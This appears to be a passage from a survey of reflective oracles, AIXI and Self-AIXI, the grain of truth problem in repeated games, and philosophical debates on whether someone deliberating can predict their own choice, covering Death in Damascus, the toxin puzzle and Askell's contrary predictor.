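The rules do not always determine the oracle's answers. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than ½, then return the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always returns 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 would also be correct, as would answering 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. By contrast, a similar agent that searches for a *proof* that it returns 1 always returns 1, because Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

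The same freedom appears in games with several equilibria. Take the earlier game in which the first player prefers a concert and the second prefers a film. If they go together, the player who prefers that event gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get 0. For each equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. With one oracle both go to the concert, and with another both go to the film. With a third, the first player goes to the concert with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓. They often miss each other, so each gets only ⅔ on average, less than either would get if they always went together.

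The players in these results all use the same oracle, which coordinates them without any agreement between them. If one player's oracle selected the concert and the other's selected the film, each would mispredict the other. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general. They consider it sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment, and suggest more tentatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

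### What programs can compute in the limit

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers, even roughly. If one could, the contrary program could run it instead of asking the oracle. The contrary program's output would then involve no chance, so the oracle would have to answer the question about that output with certainty, and the contrary program would do the opposite.

However, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, prove that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that approaches the right value, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, the program looks for answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs each program in these questions for k steps and rejects any answers that conflict with the outputs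 so far. If the remaining answers cannot be extended to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program eventually stops revising its answers for that stage.

A program can still make any particular guess about itself wrong, such as the millionth, by calculating that guess and doing the opposite. But the program halts, so later guesses approach the correct answer.

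Leike and colleagues also show that no single method can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. With the limit-computable oracle, such a method would let a program calculate the oracle's answers without querying it, and then contradict them. Some reflective oracles can still contain the solution. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a reflective oracle may assign any probability to a program that never halts. For one such program, that probability could be the number whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't.

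### AIXI and worlds that contain it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It takes actions and receives observations and rewards, without knowing what kind of world it is in. It considers every world that a program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving later rewards less weight and assuming that it will continue to plan in the same way.

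No program can carry out these calculations exactly, so the programs AIXI considers include neither AIXI itself nor any world that contains another AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls this a fundamental flaw, because real environments contain other, equally powerful systems.

A reflective oracle removes the flaw. If the possible worlds are all programs with access to the oracle, the agent's weighted average over them is also such a program. So is its method of choosing the best action, since the oracle can settle ties. When several such agents share a world, that world is therefore among those each agent considers.

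Reflective AIXI is also easier to compute than exact AIXI in one respect. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the limit-computable oracle gives the agent an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI. The paper calls reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. The algorithm would still be hopelessly slow, and the agent gets the probabilities of other programs from the oracle without having to work them out, so it does not model reasoning with limited time.

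### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game, players who learn by Bayes' rule will eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. The theorem requires each player to start with beliefs that contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they give positive probability to what the others will actually do.

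It is hard to ensure that both players have a grain of truth. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player expects the other to cooperate until day t or until the other side defects, and then defect forever. The list of possible strategies has one for each t, including one where day t never comes. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, its best reply is also on the list, so both players can have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues note that this fails if the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. For some probabilities, the best reply is then not on the list. Adding the missing best replies does not solve the problem, because it changes the players' beliefs, and the new beliefs may have best replies that are not on the list either.

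The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies for an agent who believes the other players' strategies come from that set. Leike and colleagues solved it with the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, which includes every ordinary computable strategy.

Earlier impossibility results seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that, in games like Matching Pennies, no set of strategies meets four plausible conditions at once. One condition is that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the set that takes only actions the randomised strategy takes with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's strategies break this condition, using the kind of diagonal argument that usually shows prediction is impossible. If all programs are numbered, one strategy is to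 ask the oracle on day t what program t would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is one of these programs, so on at least one day it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes. Nachbar's result therefore does not rule out learning with the oracle's strategies.

Another impossibility result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is harder to dismiss. In Matching Pennies, a rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each reward, so an exact tie has probability zero. Players then stop randomising, and either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory allows only rewards that a program can generate, which excludes almost all real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that the two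 actions tie exactly. The reply is correct, but it makes their result depend on the shared oracle maintaining a very precise balance between the actions.

### Players who do not know the game

Bayesian players can also fail if they have to learn the rules of the game. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time but could win every time by reacting to the pattern. Leike and colleagues show that both players may continue like this forever, even though each gives the other's strategy some positive probability. This happens if each starts out almost certain that any change of strategy will lead to zero reward from then on. Neither player then changes strategy, so neither finds out that this belief is false.

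*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent periodically picks a possible world at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. If all players do this in any computable game, the probability that each is playing an almost best reply approaches 1. They generally do not learn what would happen in situations that never arise.

The 2016 paper stated Kalai and Lehrer's result for players who know the game, but did not fully prove that its construction meets the result's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it does. They also drop a requirement that all players know that the others are Bayesian, and extend the construction to games with more than two actions.

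### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions, whereas AIXI plans all of them before it takes the next one. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), the agent considers many policies it might be following and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and later behaves as predicted, and then it takes the action with the highest estimate.

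The agent improves on its predicted behavior one step at a time. As it does so, it learns to predict these improvements, which makes its estimates better. Catt and colleagues argued that it eventually does as well as AIXI.

Their argument assumes that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers, but they did not show how to arrange this. Wyeth and colleagues arrange it with a reflective oracle, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently reports a similar result. The argument also makes an assumption about situations that the agent's policy does not lead to. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies this second assumption.

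For example, suppose an agent chooses every day between going right, for a reward of 6, and going left, which leads to a second choice between rewards of 10 and 0. If it predicts that it would take the 10 only half the time, it values going left at 5 and goes right. It would take the 10 if it ever went left, but it never does, so nothing corrects its prediction. AIXI would plan both choices and go left.

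*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that Catt and colleagues' proof relies on unjustified assumptions, and repairs it by making the agent act at random with a small probability ε. In the example, an agent that made 1% of its choices at random would eventually go left and find that it nearly always takes the 10, so it would estimate the value of going left at about 9.95. The repaired agent comes close to the best possible performance in the long run, but it never stops making random choices, including dangerous ones.

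### One set of beliefs about oneself and the world

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so it learns nothing about other agents from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces both with beliefs about *universes*. A universe is a complete description of how the agent and its environment behave. It generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent starts with a probability for each universe and updates these probabilities after every action and every observation.

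In the framework's most ambitious version, the agent considers all computable universes and gives simpler ones more weight. This favours universes in which agents resemble each other, because a program that contains two copies of an agent has to specify the agent's code only once.

Suppose the agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma once, against an opponent who may be similar to it. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. The agent's probabilities are:

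| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Agent defects | 10% | 40% |

To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the universes in which it takes that action. If it cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability 80%, so the agent expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it defects, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent with separate beliefs would give the opponent a 50% probability of cooperating either way. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect.

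The rule comes from *evidential* decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. The paper uses this theory instead of causal decision theory partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities of this kind. The agent may plan its whole future with this rule, or it may plan only a few steps ahead and predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI does.

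Beliefs about similarity can also make predictions more accurate. The paper bounds the total prediction error in a universe by the negative logarithm of that universe's starting probability. In the table, the bound is 1.3 bits if both players cooperate and 3.3 bits if they choose differently. With separate beliefs, each of the four cases would have probability 25%, so the bound would be 2 bits in every case. These are only upper limits, but the paper proves that linking the beliefs never increases the average error over the universes the agent considers.

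### What the convergence theorem covers

The paper's central theorem is that the agent's predictions of its observations and its own actions become accurate, with probability 1, if its starting beliefs give the true universe positive probability (a "grain of truth"). This requirement is stranger than usual because the true universe includes the agent, whose behavior depends on its beliefs. Changing the starting probabilities can change what the agent does, and therefore which universe is the true one.

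The paper meets this requirement with either a reflective oracle or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor that the programs it predicts may consult. The paper proves that such a predictor exists. It contrasts these approaches with *joint AIXI*, a design by Wyeth and Hutter that predicts actions and observations together but uses neither device. Joint AIXI's behavior lies outside the set of universes it considers, and it fails to learn some sequences of actions and observations.

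For agents that plan with the evidential rule, the theorem also requires a *grain of uncertainty*, which means the agent must give every action a positive probability in every situation. This avoids division by zero. Adding one completely random universe to those the agent considers is enough to meet the condition.

The theorem guarantees accurate predictions only for the actions the agent takes. An agent that always cooperates will learn to predict what happens when it cooperates, but it may never learn what would happen if it defected, even if it assigns a small positive probability to defecting. Its beliefs about defection can then come entirely from its starting probabilities.

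For this reason, the paper describes the outcome as a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Agents in repeated games reach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which their policies are also best given their actual similarities, only under additional conditions. Two agents that wrongly believe they are alike might cooperate for years without either discovering that it could have gained by defecting.

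## Whether someone who is deciding can also predict the decision

Learning agents such as Self-AIXI assign probabilities to their own future actions. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone making a choice cannot do this for the options in front of them. In 1977 Spohn called it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. Levi summed up the view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

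Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. A friend may think red is 70% likely, and the diner may have thought so that morning. According to Spohn and Levi, the diner has no use for such a number while choosing. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak version of this thesis, in which the diner cannot be *certain* which wine they will choose, from a strong version, in which they cannot assign the options any probabilities at all.

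The strong version also affects beliefs about other things. Suppose someone is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. They think their partner is 90% likely to worry if they go to Iraq and 10% likely if they go to Italy. If they also think their partner is 30% likely to worry overall, they must give going to Iraq a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 25%. So if they have no probability for going to Iraq, they cannot have one for their partner worrying either.

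### Bets on one's own action

Spohn's first argument starts from the usual way of measuring probabilities. If someone would pay at most 45 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and would sell that bet for no less than 45 cents, they think rain is 45% likely.

This method gives no answer for one's own actions. In an example from Rabinowicz, a person thinks action A is worth 4 less than action B. If a bet costs 10 and pays 15 if they do A, they gain 5, which is more than the 4 they lose by choosing A, so they should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize but gains them only 2, so they should refuse it and do B. Their choice depends on the size of the gain, so no single ratio makes bets on A fair, and A has no probability if a probability is a fair betting ratio.

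Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, denies that options have probabilities for the person choosing between them. Someone who prefers A to B can pay a dollar for a bet that returns a dollar if they do A, and lose nothing, because they can do A. Their betting ratio for A is therefore 1. If this is also their probability for A, they are certain they will do A. Levi holds that an action is an option only if the person's beliefs leave it open, so A would be their only option, and principles of rational choice would never have anything to reject.

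Rabinowicz objects that being willing to both bet on A and do A is not the same as being willing to bet on A. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow car may want to swerve and accelerate, but would not want to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi replies that the person controls both the bet and the action, so they have no such doubt about doing A.

Even if Levi is right about this, the bet only shows which action the person prefers. To conclude that they have no probability for A, one must assume that probabilities are just betting ratios, and that assumption is the weakest part of both arguments. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek says he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he accepted a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so. The bet is a bad measure of his confidence because it changes his chance of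 falling asleep.

Rabinowicz also describes a bet that need not affect the choice. The person agrees to a price before learning whether they will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose the bet pays a dollar if they do A, which they think is 60% likely. At 60 cents, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At 50 cents, buying gains 10 cents on average and selling loses as much. Someone who has no idea whether they will buy or sell, and wants to avoid the worse result, accepts only 60 cents. In practice people usually have some idea which it will be, and this gives them a reason to do A or avoid it.

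### Whether these probabilities have a use

Spohn argues more simply that people choose by comparing what each action would lead to. Since the probability that they will take an action has no part in this comparison, he sees no reason to say that they have such probabilities. Levi agrees that these probabilities are useless in deliberation, but concedes that someone who did not use them to evaluate the options could have them without contradiction.

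Hájek argues that it can be rational to assign probabilities to your own choices while you are still deciding. Suppose someone studies a stranger's habits, concludes that the stranger is 70% likely to order red wine, and then discovers that they are the stranger. It would be odd if they now had to give up the 70%. Or suppose someone spends weeks choosing between two universities, and one university raises its offer by $10,000. They would naturally think they had become more likely to accept that offer.

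These examples count against the claim that such probabilities are irrational. They count less against Levi's narrower claim, because neither person needs the probability in order to choose. The diner has ordered red wine seven times out of ten, which is evidence that the diner will order it again but not a reason to do so.

Hájek has a better reply to Levi's worry that principles of choice would have nothing to reject. Someone can be certain that they will choose the best option without knowing which option that is, and they deliberate to find out. The reply does not work for a reasoner who sees every consequence at once, but such a reasoner doesn't need to deliberate.

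Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), goes further and argues that beliefs about one's own choice are essential to being an agent. As someone deliberates, their confidence that they will choose an option rises and falls with how good it looks, and they have decided once they are certain. They are entitled to ignore evidence about their past choices because their new belief is self-fulfilling.

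The agent that returns 1 once it proves that it will return 1 also makes a self-fulfilling prediction, but it does so without considering whether action 1 is any good. Joyce rules this out by requiring that the belief follow from the merits of the action, and considers "I will probably do it, so I should" always a fallacy.

Joyce's view is weakest in claiming that a self-fulfilling belief needs no other evidence. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* objects that accounts of this kind assume without explanation that people can form beliefs at will. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, imagine a coin with a sentence on each side stating that the coin landed with that side up. The sentence that lands face up is always true, but someone who knows that the coin is biased should still use this knowledge to predict the result.

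### Death in Damascus

There is at least one kind of problem in which a person's probabilities for their own actions do affect which action looks best. A traveller in Damascus can stay there or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted the choice and is waiting in the predicted city. Survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
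| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Causal decision theory treats Death's location as a fact that the choice cannot change. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an action A as the sum of P(K) × u(A, K), where each K is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what one does. The formula does not include the probability of A. But if Death predicts perfectly, the probability that Death is in Aleppo equals the probability p that the traveller will go there. Going to Aleppo is then worth 10(1 − p), and staying is worth 10p.

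If the traveller is 70% sure of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 3 and Damascus 7, so they begin to favour Damascus. Once they are 70% sure of staying in Damascus, Aleppo looks better. A traveller who changed their mind completely each time would switch back and forth forever.

Brian Skyrms described a more gradual kind of deliberation. The traveller repeatedly calculates each option's value and becomes somewhat more inclined towards any option that is better than their present indecision. At p = 0.7, indecision is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 and Damascus is worth 7, so they shift towards Damascus. Suppose they shift by 2.5 percentage points for each unit of difference in value between the two cities. Then p falls from 0.7 to 0.6, then to 0.55, and approaches ½.

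At p = ½ both cities are worth 5, and so is the state of indecision. This is a *deliberational equilibrium*, a state in which no option looks better than staying in it. The equilibrium can also be at other values of p. If going to Aleppo had an extra benefit of 1, the two cities would be worth the same at p = 0.55.

Evidential decision theory avoids the instability by evaluating each city by what the traveller would expect on learning that they had chosen it. They would expect death in either case, so both cities are worth 0 whatever p is. Levi rejects problems that require probabilities for one's own options. For example, he says that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

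### When there may be no equilibrium

At p = ½ the traveller is still undecided, so something other than further reasoning must determine where they go. The philosopher William Harper described such a person as having "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, points out that it matters whether Death can predict what this device will do.

If Death cannot predict where an undecided traveller will go, the traveller survives half the time. If Death can, staying undecided means certain death and is worth 0. The traveller still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so each city seems worth 5. Both cities look better than indecision, so ½ is not an equilibrium. For the same reason, no other degree of indecision is an equilibrium either. If the traveller is certain of going to one city, the other looks better, so no equilibrium exists.

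Arif Ahmed had added the option of paying a small fee, say 0.5, to let a coin decide, where Death cannot predict how the coin will land. Tossing the coin is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. But if the traveller is certain that they will toss it, Death might be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo seems to be worth 5. Tossing is therefore not an equilibrium either, although someone who tosses survives half the time and someone who picks a city always dies.

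Ahmed considers this a counterexample to causal decision theory. Schwarz suggests that the theory may not recommend any option here, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. Under one such rule, the agent would choose the state with the highest value, which is tossing the coin.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends partly on the definition. Under a looser definition, which requires only that the two cities look equally good and the coin no better, ½ is still an equilibrium. Schwarz's stricter definition also requires comparing the options with indecision, which seems right if the traveller knows that indecision is fatal.

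### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) allows people to predict their own actions but still gives these predictions no role in the choice. One of the paper's two main examples is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether they have the intention, and the reward depends only on the scan. By noon the scan is over, so drinking would only make them ill. Someone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

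Spohn represents such problems with graphs in which arrows lead from causes to effects. In an ordinary decision graph, no arrow leads to the action, because the person treats it as up to them. A *reflexive decision graph* also includes the decision itself, along with the beliefs and desires behind it. If the person decides before midnight, one arrow leads from the decision to drinking the toxin, and another leads to the result of the scan. Spohn then works out what to decide as follows:

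1. Remove the decision from the graph, and draw an arrow from drinking to the scan. This does not mean that drinking affects an earlier scan. It records that the two have a common cause.
2. Remove any arrows that now lead to drinking, so that it is again up to the person.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in this simplified graph.

Suppose the illness is as bad as losing $1,000 and the scanner is reliable. Drinking is then worth $9,000 and not drinking is worth nothing. So it is rational to decide before midnight to drink, and then to drink at noon without reconsidering.

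In the full graph, the person knows what they are deciding and can predict what they will do. The simplified graph determines the choice and assigns no probability to the action. Spohn therefore no longer claims that people who are deciding have no probabilities for their own actions, but he still holds that these probabilities are useless for choosing.

The argument requires a person who can decide early and stick to the decision. Someone who reconsidered at noon would see that they could avoid the illness without losing anything. Spohn, who had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, uses the same method to argue for taking only the closed box. This argument requires the decision to influence a prediction made before the person has heard of the boxes. Spohn suggests that the person was committed to the choice all along, much as people believe that there are no polar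 bears in Africa without having thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

The method would also give a definite answer in Death in Damascus if Death responds to a decision the traveller has already made. Both cities would then be worth 0, and the traveller should pay for the coin.

### Predictions that reach the chooser

The diner's friend can predict the order more easily by keeping the prediction secret. In 1960 Donald MacKay considered what happens if the person choosing hears the prediction. Suppose a scientist calculates from a complete description of the diner's brain that the diner will order red wine. If the diner hears and believes this, their brain is no longer in the state the scientist described, so the calculation may no longer apply. The scientist could look for a prediction that would be correct if the diner believed it, but it might be wrong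 if they didn't. MacKay concluded that the diner is not bound to accept any such prediction, even if onlookers would be right to believe it.

This argument only works if the diner's belief affects the choice. It doesn't apply to the prediction that the diner will not order a glass of petrol, which is correct whether or not the diner believes it.

In 1965 Michael Scriven described a chooser who wants to prove every prediction wrong. He argued that keeping the prediction secret does not help if the chooser has the same information and computing power as the predictor, because the chooser can repeat the calculation and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both sides could finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more time one has, the more the other needs, and there may be no way to give both enough.

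In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Ismael considers a device that, like a contrary person, acts against any prediction of its behavior that someone reveals to it. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle. In a deterministic world, where the present state and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, this intelligence could supposedly predict the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if it had to reveal its prediction to the device.

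The intelligence could not give the device a correct prediction, because the device would do the opposite of what it was told. The device can still be determined. It can be a simple circuit, and the laws of nature can fix both what the intelligence says and how the circuit responds. An observer outside this world could calculate both in advance without telling either of them. The paradox shows that someone inside a deterministic world may be unable to correctly announce every future event to everyone it concerns.

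Some philosophers have used the paradox to defend compatibilism, the view that people can have free will in a deterministic world. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) rejects this argument. The device gives a reason to agree with Syrakos, since it acts contrary to every prediction and nobody thinks that a simple circuit has free will.

### Askell's limit on prediction

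Askell argues in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that if agents are free to choose, one cannot always predict what they will do, even with full information about them and their situation, and even if they do not choose at random. This claim is weaker than Levi's thesis because it allows many accurate predictions during deliberation, but stronger because it also covers predictions by other people.

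In Askell's example, a machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they do not see its predictions. Bob likes to rebel. If a prediction gives him a probability of at least 50% of doing something, he does not do it, and otherwise he does. The researchers now ask the machine what Bob will do if he sees its answer. Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- *Prediction:* some method correctly predicts the outcome of every process.
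- *Rebellion:* some process always does the opposite of what a prediction says it will do.
- *Co-implementation:* the second process can receive its prediction from the first.

The third assumption is hard to deny, since nothing seems to stop the researchers from showing Bob the screen. Denying the second means saying that Bob cannot act against what he reads. Askell thinks this might be plausible if Bob were predicting himself, because he might be unable to avoid an accurate prediction between forming an intention and acting on it, but it is much less plausible if a machine makes the prediction. Askell therefore suggests giving up the first assumption, and adds that this may not matter much, because the assumption fails in cases where the prediction affects what it predicts.

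The machine can predict exactly what Bob would do after each possible forecast, so the example does not show that anything about him is unknowable. But no forecast it could put on the screen would be correct, because Bob's response has a sharp threshold. If he responded gradually, some forecast would remain correct after he read it. The argument depends little on the idea of freedom, since it works for anything that can follow Bob's rule, including Ismael's device.

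Askell also uses Bob to question Joyce's claim that a person's belief about how likely they are to do something is never a reason for or against doing it. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, then believing that he will probably do something gives him a reason not to do it.

### What counts as a decision

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. They trace Levi's view to Frank Ramsey, who in 1929 distinguished trying to discover whether something is true from having the power to make it true. On Ramsey's view, a diner who leans towards red wine has a half-formed intention, and only a completed intention gives them grounds for a belief about what they will order. Joyce counts the half-formed intention as already involving a belief.

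Both sides agree that a deliberator and an observer find out what the deliberator will do in different ways. Liu and Price compare deliberating with being asked whether you believe it is raining. You answer by considering the weather, not by examining your own mind. Similarly, the diner answers "What will I order?" by considering which wine would be better. They add that it is easy to describe an agent that does have probabilities for its present options. One example is a person and a phone assistant that predicts the person's choices from past purchases, counted together as one agent.

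Some disputes remain whichever words one uses. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's leaning towards one city affects where they should expect Death to be, whether one calls it a belief or an intention. Causal and evidential decision theory also disagree about what it is rational to do about the coin.

The toxin puzzle depends more directly on what counts as a decision. If the person can make the decision before midnight, Spohn's graph describes their situation and they should drink. If they can still choose at noon, what they made earlier was only a plan, and they have no reason to carry it out.

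Bob's rule logically implies that no forecast on the screen can be right, whether or not we say that he deliberates, chooses freely or makes a decision.
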